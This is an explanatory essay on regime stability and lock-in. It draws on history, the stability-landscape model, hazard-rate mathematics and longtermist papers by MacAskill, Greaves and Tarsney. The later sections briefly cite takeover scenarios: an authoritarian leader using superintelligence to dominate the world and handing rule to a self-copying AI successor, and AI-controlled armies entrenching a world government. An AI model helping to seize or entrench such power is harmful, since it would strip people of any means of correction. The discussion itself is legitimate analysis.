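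### When the form changes and the substance lasts

Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that the monarchy created France's centralised administration and that the Revolution did not get rid of it. Before 1789, royal officials called intendants supervised the provinces for the king's council. Tocqueville read their correspondence in the archives at Tours and found that a parish might wait two or three years for permission to repair its steeple. The revolutionaries abolished the intendants and gave the new departments elected administrations. In 1800 Napoleon put an appointed prefect in charge of each department, and Tocqueville thought prefects were much the same sort of official as intendants.

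If he was right, the formal rules underwent one of the sharpest breaks in European history, but people trying to get a steeple repaired would have noticed less change.

Later historians accept part of this. François Furet, in *Interpreting the French Revolution* (1978), defended the idea that the Revolution continued the monarchy's work of building a central state. But studies of the provinces suggest that the old monarchy was weaker than Tocqueville described. William Beik's *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France* (1985) showed that Louis XIV governed Languedoc largely by cooperating with local elites and sharing tax revenue with them. Napoleon's prefects faced far fewer privileged bodies that could obstruct them, partly because the Revolution had abolished those bodies. There is good evidence for a trend towards central control, but not for the claim that the state had as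 much control before 1789 as after it.

The system was also interrupted. Tocqueville himself wrote that the Revolution had destroyed the monarchy's great institutions and that they were restored in 1800. Centralisation in France thus returned after a decade, and a forecaster would have had to decide beforehand whether a system with such a gap counted as lasting.

### Fixed except by vote or argument

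Some people want to fix how a society changes and leave everything else open. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest voting and moral reflection as endorsed sources of change. They add that even people with no settled view of the future might want such a system, to give later generations good conditions for working out their own views.

Whether such a system is locked in depends on which part of it we mean. Its laws are not locked in under the ability definition, because voters can change them, or under the duration definition, because voters probably will. The voting procedure may be locked in under both definitions. Under the uncertainty definition, setting up the procedure is a lock-in event if it rules out many outcomes that were possible before, such as permanent dictatorship. If it also changes how good we should expect the future to be, it is a case of persistent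 path-dependence. However, if voters' preferences never change, the laws may be as fixed as the procedure.

A procedure for change can also be used to abolish itself. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had arrested or driven out many of their opponents, so the vote was far from free, but it formally met the constitution's requirements for an amendment. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited legislature. One with "continuing" omnipotence can change any law but can never give up its power to do so, which preserves that power for every later legislature. One with "self-embracing" omnipotence can give the power up, but only once.

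The case for entrenching that limit is strong over long periods, because leaving the rules of change unprotected lets a later faction decide whether further change is allowed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually end up in one. If an open society has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of falling under a regime that permits no further change, its chance of still being open is 37% after 1,000 years and less than 1% after 5,000.

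But the people who entrench a procedure may get it wrong. If the American founders had permanently fixed the electorate of 1789, which in most states was mainly white men with property, voting would still have been an endorsed source of change, even though most adults were excluded from it. The Forethought paper warns that protecting a process may take some of the same methods as locking in specific values, and that it is important not to entrench anything that would block progress. One could entrench only the general requirement that later people be able to reverse earlier decisions. But whoever judged which reforms met that requirement would have the kind of power that the Supreme Court exercised in *Plessy* and *Brown*.

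### One country or the whole world

A regime that is secure against everyone inside its borders can still fall to an outsider. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew it. A claim that one country's regime is locked in therefore has to account for foreign powers as well. MacAskill thinks a single country could use AGI to entrench its own institutions, but that this would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could stably keep its share of global power.

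A global claim such as "dictatorship will last" could mean that a particular dictatorship will survive, that all of them will, or that at least one will. Suppose there are 100 dictatorships, each with an independent 90% chance of surviving the century. The chance that all of them survive is about 1 in 38,000, while the chance that at least one does is practically 100%. Real regimes are not independent of one another; several communist governments in eastern Europe fell within months of each other in 1989. Such links make it more likely that all regimes survive together or all fall together.

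A global feature can also consist of many local ones. If a hundred countries each became impossible to conquer, no single value system would dominate, but the division of the world among them might be as permanent as any empire. People under the worst of those governments might still be able to flee to another country, which they could not do under a world government.

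## Stability: what a state must withstand

Whether a regime is stable depends on the threat it faces. Portugal's dictatorship survived a plot by its defence minister in 1961 and the incapacity of its founder, António Salazar, in 1968, but not a revolt in the middle ranks of its army. In April 1974 a movement of captains and majors, tired of fighting colonial wars, overthrew it in a day.

A state is stable only relative to a class of disturbances, so anyone who claims that a state is stable has to specify which kinds of disturbance it can survive, how large, and how frequent. Frequency matters because a treasury that can pay for one bad harvest may not be able to pay for three in a row. A claim of lock-in has to cover a very wide class, since over many centuries a regime will probably face most of the kinds of disturbance that regimes can face.

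### A ball in a landscape

Scientists who study stability often picture a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position, x, represents the state of the system, and the ball rolls downhill on ground of height V(x). Friction is strong enough that the ball stops at the bottom of a valley without overshooting. A simple example is V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 and a hill between them at x = 0.

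An equilibrium is a point where the ground is level, so a ball at rest stays there. This landscape has three. The one on the hilltop is unstable, because the slightest push sends the ball down one side. The two valley bottoms are locally stable, meaning the ball returns to them after a small push. The basin of attraction of the right-hand valley is every position from which the ball rolls back to x = 1, here every x above zero.

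Suppose the ball is at x = 1. A push of 0.9 to the left moves it to 0.1, and it rolls back. A push of 1.1 moves it to −0.1, and it rolls into the other valley. Two pushes of 0.6 will also move it across if the second comes before it has rolled far back from the first, although neither would do so alone.

If the pushes never stop, the ball moves around in one valley for a long time and occasionally crosses to the other. Physicists call such a state metastable. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) describes a particle that typically stays stuck at the bottom of a well for long periods and rarely moves to another. An observer who arrives during one of these periods can't easily tell a metastable state from a permanent one.

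### Recovering quickly and surviving large shocks

The ecologist C. S. Holling argued in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) that ecologists were using one word for two properties. He defined "stability" as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with faster return and less fluctuation meaning greater stability. He defined "resilience" as its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among its parts. In the landscape, the speed of return depends on how sharply the ground curves at the bottom of the valley, while resilience depends on how wide the valley is and how high its lowest edge stands above the bottom.

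Stability and resilience can conflict. The spruce budworm, an insect, is extremely rare in the forests of eastern Canada for decades at a time, then multiplies and kills most of the mature balsam fir. When Holling wrote, there had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out spruce and birch, which the budworm harms less or not at all, so the outbreaks stop the fir from taking over. They also clear the way for young trees, which later feed the budworm. By Holling's definitions, the forest has very low stability, which gives it high resilience. He also cites thirty years of data on Canada's major forest insects, in which populations in harsh climates fluctuated more widely than those in mild climates but withstood extreme weather better.

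Forty years of steady lake trout catches in Lake Michigan were poor evidence that the population was resilient. Fishermen caught about six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes by way of a canal. There were few lampreys when the collapse came, and Holling concluded that decades of heavy fishing had already shrunk the basin of attraction, so something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not. Nobody can check that, and a new parasite might have done great damage to an unfished population too.

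Something similar may be true of regimes. Frequent changes of government look unstable, but they may help a regime last by giving the losers a reason to wait for the next election instead of attacking the rules. A ruler who suppresses every small protest may keep society calm but leave it with no practice in handling a large one. These are hypotheses, and many turbulent regimes have fallen. Holling's distinction still applies, so a forecast of long survival depends mainly on a regime's resilience, rather than on the stability measured by calm and a quick return to order.

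### How long the ball stays

For the landscape there is a formula for how long the ball will stay in its valley. The equation of motion is dx = −V′(x)dt + σdW. The first term moves the ball downhill, and the second adds a continual stream of small random pushes, whose strength is σ. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the proofs of the result, which chemists used for decades before mathematicians fully proved it in 2004. If a is the bottom of the valley, b is the top of the hill and ΔV is the difference in height between them, the mean time to reach the other valley is approximately

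T ≈ 2π / √(V″(a) × |V″(b)|) × exp(2ΔV/σ²).

Here V″ measures how sharply the ground curves. In the example, ΔV is 1/4. The curvatures are 2 at the bottom and −1 at the top, so the factor in front of the exponential is about 4.44.

| Noise, σ² | exp(2ΔV/σ²) | Mean escape time | Chance of escape within 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | About 660 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | About 98,000 | 1% |
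| 0.025 | 485 million | About 2.2 billion | 0.00005% |

(The formula becomes more accurate as the noise gets weaker, so the first row is the roughest.)

Halving σ² makes the typical push only 29% smaller, but it squares the exponential. Between the first two rows, this lengthens the stay from some hundreds of units to nearly a hundred thousand. Doubling the height of the hill also squares the exponential.

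Berglund's sketch of the proof shows why the effect is so large. It divides time into equal stretches and treats each as an attempt to escape. An attempt succeeds only if the random pushes line up well enough to carry the ball to the top of the hill, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the hill gets higher or the pushes get weaker. After a failed attempt, the ball is back near the bottom, so the next attempt starts afresh. The chance of escape per unit of time is therefore roughly constant, however long the ball has already stayed.

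This makes past survival hard to interpret. The ball has an 86% chance of going 100 units without escaping in the first row and a 99.9% chance in the second. Surviving that long is therefore likely in both cases, even though one state lasts about 150 times as long as the other.

The curvature at the bottom of the valley sets the speed of recovery. It affects the mean escape time only through the factor in front of the exponential, where greater curvature shortens that time. If the hill stays the same height, a valley bottom that curves four times as sharply returns the ball four times as fast but halves the mean escape time. So in this model, too, Holling's two properties can conflict.

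As long as the hill has a finite height and the pushes continue, the ball will eventually cross it with probability one, so no regime that resembles the ball is permanent. But the duration definition of lock-in does not require permanence, and almost anyone would count a regime with a mean escape time of two billion years as locked in.

### The landscape moves

The main fault of the analogy is that it treats the landscape as fixed. Trade, technology, population and belief all change which arrangements are easy for a society to maintain. Adding a gentle slope to the example, so that V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + hx, shows how much this matters. As h rises, the right-hand valley becomes shallower. At h = 0.2 the hill rises only 0.082 above that valley, and with σ² at 0.05 the mean escape time falls from 98,000 units to about 150. At h = 0.385 the valley disappears, and the ball rolls away without a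 push.

An escape time of 98,000 years for the present landscape would thus be a forecast only if the landscape stayed much the same for that long. Undoing a change in the landscape may not bring the old state back, because the ball may already be at the bottom of another valley. Holling reports that when fishing for herring and whitefish eased in two of the Great Lakes, the populations showed no sign of returning to their former levels.

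The formula also assumes that the pushes are small and independent, but wars and plagues are neither. When occasional pushes are very large, the ball can clear the hill in a single jump. The width of the valley then matters more than the height of the hill, and weakening the pushes prolongs the ball's stay by much less than it would if all of them were small.

A society may also go round in cycles instead of settling at a resting point. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* partly solves this problem by extending the result to many systems that don't simply roll downhill. But nobody knows how to measure the height of a hill in politics, and small errors in the exponent greatly change the estimated escape time. If the true value of 2ΔV/σ² were anywhere between 8 and 12, the mean escape time in the original landscape could be anything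 from 13,000 to 720,000 units. The ball model is therefore useful for identifying which things matter for survival, but it can't predict how many years a government has left.

### Regimes that nobody gains by challenging

Social scientists explain a regime's persistence differently, starting with the people who could change it. A regime is self-enforcing when no group able to change it would gain by trying, given what that group expects everyone else to do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applied this idea to limits on government. He argued that democracy is stable only if officials have an interest in respecting those limits, which depends on whether citizens can coordinate against an official who oversteps them.

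In a made-up example, a ruler can seize 3 units of wealth from either of two groups. Revolting costs each participating group 1 unit and succeeds only if both take part. If the ruler robs only the first group, the second would lose 1 unit by revolting and gain nothing immediately, so it doesn't join. The first group expects this and submits, because revolting alone would fail and raise its loss from 3 units to 4. The ruler can do the same to the second group the next year.

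Now suppose each group expects the other to help it if it is the victim, but to stop helping if it ever stays at home itself. By helping, the second group then gives up 1 now to avoid losing 3 later. A ruler who foresees a joint revolt leaves both groups alone, so neither has to give up anything. The laws and the armies are the same in both versions, and each pattern of behaviour sustains itself once people expect it, like the two valleys in the landscape.

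To act together, the groups must agree on what counts as overstepping, which is hard when an abuse hurts one of them and benefits the other. A written constitution can help by making the limits visible to everyone. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* gives three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. The constitution must set clear public limits on the ruler, be a bargain from which both ruler and citizens gain, and serve all the politically important groups. As de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) point out in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, the central government of a federation may overwhelm the provinces, and the provinces may refuse to contribute. The rules must therefore be worth keeping for politicians at both levels.

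Dictators face a version of the same problem. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) starts from a leader's temptation to refuse to pay costly debts to past supporters. If he could cheat them one at a time without consequences, few people would risk their lives to put him in power. Myerson's solution is a court or council where supporters learn how the leader treats the others and can turn on him together. A dictator may therefore be more secure if he creates a body that can remove him.

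Whether a regime is self-enforcing also depends on which disturbances are considered. Under the standard test, a regime is self-enforcing if no party would gain by changing its behaviour while all the others carry on as before. A regime can pass that test for each of four generals and still fall if all four act together. It can also fall when people's expectations change, even if their interests don't, and expectations are hard to observe from outside where people hide their opposition.

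### Institutions that alter their own conditions

In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, the economist Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin (2004) explain how a self-enforcing regime, which nobody has a reason to depart from, can end without an outside shock. They note that whether an institution is self-enforcing depends on conditions such as how rich a city is or how well armed its families are, and that the institution itself may slowly change those conditions. They call such a condition a quasi-parameter, because one can treat it as fixed in the short run but not in the long run.

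An institution is self-reinforcing if its effects widen the range of circumstances in which people find it best to comply, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. The range can change slowly without any change in behaviour, because people rarely notice small shifts in the underlying conditions, and even those who do will usually stick to the old rules as long as they expect others to. Behaviour then tends to change suddenly, in a crisis, after a long period in which little seemed to be happening.

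Greif and Laitin's main historical case compares medieval Genoa and Venice, both trading cities in which powerful clans shared control. Genoa became a self-governing commune around 1096, and peace held there because each of the two leading clans was strong enough to deter the other from attacking. Cooperation made the city rich, but this also made control of it more valuable. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened northern Italy, which gave the clans good reason to stay united. When civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, Genoa was as free from outside danger as it had been before 1154, but this time the clans went to war with each other.

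In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, got the clans to accept a new system. Each year the city hired an outsider, the podestà, who governed with his own soldiers and judges and was paid at the end of his term. A clan that seized the city would have no reason to pay him, so his threat to help the opponents of any clan that tried was credible. This kept the peace for a while. But the clans still feared one another, so they went on fortifying their quarters and building networks of dependants, and families joined into larger alliances under a common surname. Commoners grew rich from trade and formed their own faction, and eventually no podestà could keep the factions in balance.

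Clans in Venice had also fought for the office of doge, the head of state. From the eleventh century the Venetians limited the doge's powers and shared out offices and profits among the important clans, whatever their military strength. Committees chosen partly by lot nominated each new doge, and no family could have two members on the same committee. Every clan had a stake in this system and expected the rest to unite against any clan that tried to take over. Private armies brought little advantage, so the clans invested less in them, and takeovers became even harder over time.

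The contrast between Genoa before 1154 and after 1164 is the best evidence in the case, because a similar outside situation led to peace the first time and war the second. But it covers only one city in one century, and other things also changed between 1154 and 1164. Greif and Laitin also leave open why the two cities adopted such different systems, so an earlier difference between them might explain part of what followed.

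They also claim that an institution will eventually fail unless it at least weakly reinforces itself. Taken strictly, this is too strong. An institution that loses 10% of its original safety margin in one century, 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after and so on undermines itself forever but never loses more than 20% in total. The claim holds when the losses don't taper off in this way, but even then, an institution with a wide enough margin could undermine itself for centuries before anyone noticed.

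An institution can also grow stronger without becoming more beneficial. Greif and Laitin suggest that a successful public pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children, so there are fewer workers to pay for each pensioner. The pension then becomes worse value, but the growing share of elderly voters makes it harder to abolish.

Venice's system never collapsed from within. Napoleon ended the republic in 1797 with an army that no arrangement among Venetian families could have stopped. (He ended Genoa's republic in the same year. It had kept the name through several constitutions and periods of foreign rule.)

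### Warning signs

If a valley becomes shallower before it disappears, it might be possible to detect the change in time. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). As a system approaches a tipping point, the bottom of its valley flattens and it takes longer to recover from small pushes, which is called critical slowing down. The effects of successive pushes then accumulate, so fluctuations become larger and each measurement becomes more like the one before it.

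The table shows these effects in the tilted landscape for small pushes and one measurement per unit of time. The correlation is between each measurement and the next.

| Slope, h | Time to recover from half of a small push | Correlation | Variance, compared with no slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| 0.385 | Never recovers | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit |

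Some evidence for these signals comes from outside models. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues found rising correlation before all eight of the ancient climate shifts they examined. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The experiment is stronger evidence than the climate study because the ecologists knew what was destabilising the food web and had a comparison lake.

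Studies of past collapses have neither advantage. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the ones that had collapsed by chance. They reported that this selection raised the rate of false alarms. A run of bad luck large enough to end a system can look like slowing down when only collapsed systems are examined.

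The closest test on human societies is probably *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), also by Scheffer and colleagues. They used yearly data on building activity in what is now the southwestern United States and found signs of slowing down before repeated upheavals in Pueblo culture. This suggests the method can work on a society, but building activity does not measure how secure a government is, and the study began with upheavals archaeologists already knew about.

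To work on regimes, the method would need a variable that tracks support for the regime and has been measured in the same way for a long time. In the example, telling a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.27 with reasonable confidence takes more than 400 measurements at each slope. Collecting that many for each period would take over 30 years with monthly data and over four centuries with yearly data. The government must not be able to falsify the figures, and the shocks must not become larger or more frequent, because that would also increase the variance. Researchers would also have to apply the same test to regimes that survived, to find out how often it gives a false alarm.

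All of this would help only with regimes that weaken gradually. In the first row of the escape-time table, the ball leaves its valley after about 660 units on average even though the landscape never changes, so there is no slowing down to detect. A regime in that position could show no early-warning signals in the year before it fell.

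## Persistence: how low the chance of ending must be

A regime with a 99% chance of surviving each year has only about an even chance of surviving 69 years and a less than 1% chance of surviving 500. Lock-in requires a yearly chance of ending far below 1%. How far below depends on how long the regime has to last and how probable its survival has to be, and the duration definition does not specify either number.

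### What a yearly chance adds up to

The hazard rate, r, is the chance per unit of time that a state ends, given that it has lasted so far. If r is constant, as it roughly was for the ball in its valley, the probability that a state survives for t years is e^(−rt). Its half-life, the time it has a 50% chance of surviving, is 0.693/r, and its average duration is 1/r.

The formula also gives the highest yearly hazard a regime can have if it is to last a chosen length of time with a chosen probability.

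| Time to survive | Highest yearly hazard for an even chance | Highest yearly hazard for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 144 | 1 in 949 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,443 | 1 in 9,491 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 289,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion |

An even chance of lasting a million years requires the annual chance of ending, r, to be about 7×10⁻⁷. A 90% chance requires r to be about 1×10⁻⁷, and a 99% chance requires r to be about 69 times lower than for an even chance.

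Requiring a state to last a given time on average is a weaker test than requiring that it probably last that long. A state with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year lasts a million years on average, but it has only a 37% chance of lasting that long, because a few very long survivals pull the average up. Greaves and MacAskill define persistent states by expected duration, so a state can meet their definition even if it will probably end before its expected duration.

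Hazards from separate causes add together. Suppose a regime has a yearly chance of 0.6% of falling to a coup, 0.3% of falling to a foreign army, and 0.1% of ending in any other way. Its total hazard is 1%. If it eliminated coups and invasions, the remaining 0.1% would still give it a half-life of only 693 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard from all other causes would have to shrink by a further factor of more than 1,400, and those include causes nobody has thought of. Evidence that a regime has dealt with the two or three most common causes of collapse therefore shows that it may last for centuries, but not that it is locked in.

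### States that might never end

If the hazard is constant, however low, a state will eventually end with probability one. If r(t) is the hazard at time t, the probability of surviving to time T is e^(−H), where H is the integral of r(t) from now until T. A state therefore has a chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard falls towards zero fast enough for H to stay finite as T goes to infinity.

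Three hypothetical regimes all start with a hazard of 1% a year. The first regime's hazard stays at 1%. After t years, the second's is 1/(100 + t) and the third's is 100/(100 + t)².

| Years | Survival, constant hazard | Survival, slowly falling hazard | Survival, quickly falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 40% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% | 37% |
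| 1 million | Practically zero | 0.01% | 37% |
| For ever | Zero | Zero | 37% |

After a million years the second regime has a yearly hazard of only about one in a million, yet it is certain to end eventually because its total hazard grows without limit. The third regime's total hazard approaches 1, so its chance of lasting forever is e⁻¹, or 37%. Nearly all of its risk comes in the first thousand years.

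A small hazard that nobody can remove would change the last row but hardly affect the others. Adding a one-in-ten-million chance of ending each year to the third regime lowers its chance of lasting a million years from 37% to 33%, and its chance of lasting for ever to zero. Some such hazard probably applies to every regime, since the stars will eventually burn out. The finite-total condition therefore matters only for claims that a regime could last literally "for ever" or "indefinitely". A claim that it could last a million years requires only a low enough total hazard over that period.

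### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime's hazard can fall if the regime uses its time in power to make itself more secure. In an example from *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025), the leaders of a new world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders need no grand plan at the start, and a group that at first secures only its own position may later lock in particular laws or values.

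The outcome depends on each term's chance of ending in failure, which he does not give. The table uses his doubling terms, with an assumed 10% chance that the first ends in failure. In one version the chance halves with each term, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, and in the other it stays at 10%.

| Terms completed | Years since the start | Survival if the failure chance halves | Survival if it stays at 10% |
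|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 86% | 81% |
| 3 | 70 | 83% | 73% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81% | 35% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 81% | 17% |
| No limit | For ever | 81% | Zero |

In the halving version, the failure chances add up to 20%, so the regime has a good chance of never ending. In the other version, the chance of failure stays at 10% per term, so the total grows without limit and the regime is bound to fail at some point. But because each term is twice as long as the last, the yearly hazard still halves from one term to the next, and the regime has about a one-in-six chance of outlasting a million years. Its long survival depends mainly on the lengthening terms. If every term lasted ten years, with the same 10% chance of failure, the regime's half-life would be 66 years.

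Both versions would be hard for the leaders to achieve. For the failure chance to halve while the term doubles, the yearly hazard has to fall to about a quarter each time. The third term also runs from year 30 to year 70, by which time most of the founders will be dead, so the regime has to get through a succession while its hazard falls steeply. MacAskill thinks that escape velocity may already be attainable, because AGI could arrive within years or decades. That depends on what the technology could do about problems like succession, and the pattern of doubling is not by itself evidence for it.

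His argument about timing holds up better. The point of no return, he argues, may come well before anyone has the means to keep power indefinitely. In the halving version, the regime begins with secure control for only a decade but has an 81% chance of lasting forever. That chance rises to 90% if it survives the first term and 95% if it survives the second. Opponents who wait until its institutions look permanent will have missed the years when it was most vulnerable.

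MacAskill hopes that careful deliberation could extend itself in the same way. A one-month pause in developing the most advanced AI might persuade decision-makers that they need another month, and then several more. A one-month global convention might adopt a constitution for a single year while it worked on a better one. In a reply to the essay, a reader named Jacob Watts pointed out that rulers who want power will go on wanting it, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds, so it is less clear why each period of deliberation should lead to a longer one. He added that a series of ever longer constitutions looks rather like gradual lock-in. His first point is supported by the fact that even if each monthly renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of twelve in a row is 28%.

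### Whether an open society must eventually close

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that, by the same mathematics, a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. Over millions of years, this seems to prove that every open society will close.

The argument is a proof only if a society can never leave the closed state. Suppose a society enters that state at a rate of *a* per year and leaves it at a rate of *b* per year. In the long run, it spends a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its time closed. With *a* at one in a thousand, the results for different exit rates are as follows.

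| Yearly chance of leaving the closed state | Average length of a closed period | Share of time spent closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 99.9% |
| Zero | For ever | 100% in the end |

In the first three rows, the society closes and reopens without end. This is somewhat reassuring in the first row but very little reassurance in the third, so the argument still holds in a weaker form. If closed states are much harder to leave than to enter, the society will be closed most of the time. But this version needs evidence about how often closed societies reopen, which a claim about what happens "eventually" does not provide.

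The argument also assumes that the chance of closing stays fixed, but an open society might learn from its narrow escapes. If its hazard fell from 1% a year towards zero, as the third regime's did above, it would have a 37% chance of staying open forever. A defender could answer that such a society is in effect locked in to openness. That is fair, but it makes the claim close to a truism, since every society either keeps running a risk or stops.

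The argument also gives no basis for predicting which permanent state will occur. Suppose that each year brings 3 chances in 10,000 of permanent tyranny, 6 of permanent democracy and 1 of extinction, and that none of them can be undone. The final probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. Halving all three rates doubles the average wait from 1,000 years to 2,000 but leaves those probabilities unchanged. Halving only the rate for tyranny cuts its final probability to 18%. If entry into some permanent state is inevitable, the relative rates determine the long-run probabilities, and in the long run delay helps only if people use the time to change those relative rates.

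### A difference lasts only if both alternatives last

Greaves and MacAskill use persistent states to answer the wash-out objection. They look for situations where the world might soon settle into one of two or more persistent states that differ a lot in value, and where somebody can affect which one it enters. Their main example is human survival versus extinction. In an example where people survive either way, they imagine an authoritarian leader who is first to develop superintelligence, uses it to dominate the world, and hands control to an AI successor built to share his goals. The successor could copy itself indefinitely, and they think its rule could last as long as civilisation does.

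The 2019 version of the paper, in which Greaves and MacAskill called these "attractor states", also suggested a more ordinary political example, a strong world government whose institutions might persist indefinitely once created. Like Bostrom's singleton, such a government would have no rival states, so the hazard they pose drops out of the sum. The paper cited surveillance and AI-controlled armies as ways to reduce the hazards of revolution and coups.

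In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney shows why the persistence of one state isn't enough for people to make a lasting difference. He considers people who try to put the world into a target state S when it would otherwise have been in ¬S, which covers everything else. Their success makes a lasting difference only if the world would then stay in S and would have stayed in ¬S without them. He calls events that would end this difference nullifying events. A negative one puts the world into ¬S whichever state it was in before, and a positive one puts it into S. After the first event of either kind, the world's state no longer depends on where it started. The rate r in his model is therefore the sum of the rates of negative and positive events, and the difference has a probability of e^(−rt) of still existing after t years.

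Suppose a country adopts a good constitution that has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year. If it had not done so, it would have had a 2% chance each year of adopting the same constitution anyway. The constitution has a half-life of about 6,900 years, but the difference made by adopting it now has a half-life of 34 years. That difference usually ends in the year the country would otherwise have adopted the constitution, which leaves no trace because the country already has it.

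The same goes for preventing something bad. If a free society avoids a tyranny that would have lasted a million years, but then has a 1% chance each year of falling to an equally bad and equally durable one, the benefit lasts about a century on average rather than a million years.

So Tarsney's r is at least as high as a regime's own hazard rate, and sometimes far higher. Historians can at best estimate the hazard rate from how long regimes lasted. To estimate r, they must also judge what would have happened otherwise. A regime can be locked in under the duration definition even though its founding made little difference, because a regime just like it would have arisen anyway.

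For the same reason, extinction is a less clear-cut example of persistence than it looks. Greaves and MacAskill call the non-existence of humanity an obvious persistent state, because humans would almost certainly never evolve again. But Tarsney defines his target state as the existence of any intelligent civilisation within reach, so the replacements for humanity that MacAskill considers would count as positive nullifying events.

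### How low the rate has to be

Tarsney asks how low r must be before an attempt to improve the far future beats a good way of helping people now. He compares two uses of $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as one unit of value. Spending it on pandemic research adds a small amount, p, to the probability that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, which is when his far future begins.

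He deliberately chooses a pessimistic value for p. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he sets p at 2×10⁻¹⁴.

In his steady-state model, people never settle other stars, and civilisation produces a constant value v each year. The expected value of the research is

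p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

with the integral running from the start of the far future to the time when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which he puts at 500 million years. Unless r is tiny, the integral is close to 1/r, so the whole expression is about pv/r. Tarsney sets v at 600,000 units a year, roughly today's level. Then pv is 1.2×10⁻⁸, and the research wins only if r is below 0.000000012 per year. That means an average wait of 83 million years for the first nullifying event. He considers this extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it on its own.

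Under milder assumptions, $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion and the civilisation of the far future produces 100 times as much value per year as today's, so pv becomes 0.006. The research is then the better choice if r is below 0.006 per year, which corresponds to an average wait of 167 years before the end. The required persistence is lower than in the previous case by a factor of 500,000. So no single hazard rate makes a state durable enough to be worth influencing. The threshold depends on how much is at stake each year and how much anybody can do about it.

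The cubic-growth model assumes that people start settling other stars at the beginning of the far future and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The formula becomes

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

where w is the yearly value produced around each settled star and n(t) is the number of stars reached by time t. Tarsney supposes that an average star supports 300 million people. A sphere that expands at a steady speed has a volume that grows with the cube of time, so n(t) does too for as long as the density of stars stays the same. The research now wins if r is below about 0.000135 per year, an average wait of some 7,400 years. He thinks that this is towards the high end of plausible long-run rates, so the condition might well hold.

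The value of the research is very sensitive to r. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so dividing r by ten can multiply the value by 10,000. The research is worth 3.3 units at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and about 33,000 units at 1 in 100,000. Even at the lower rate, 99% of the value arrives within the first million years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists may have reason to think in thousands or millions of years, but less reason to think in billions.

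Both thresholds are for the survival of civilisation. Tarsney says the model also applies to institutions and moral values, but with different numbers for p, r and the value at stake. He suspects that r would be much higher, because people can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails.

### States that last but are not lastingly good

Near the end of the paper, Tarsney raises a worry that an earlier draft called "neutral attractors". A large interstellar civilisation might last for a very long time even if its good institutions did not. If it shifted between good and terrible ways of living, the expected value of preserving it could be close to zero. People could then affect the far future for a very long time without making it any better in expectation.

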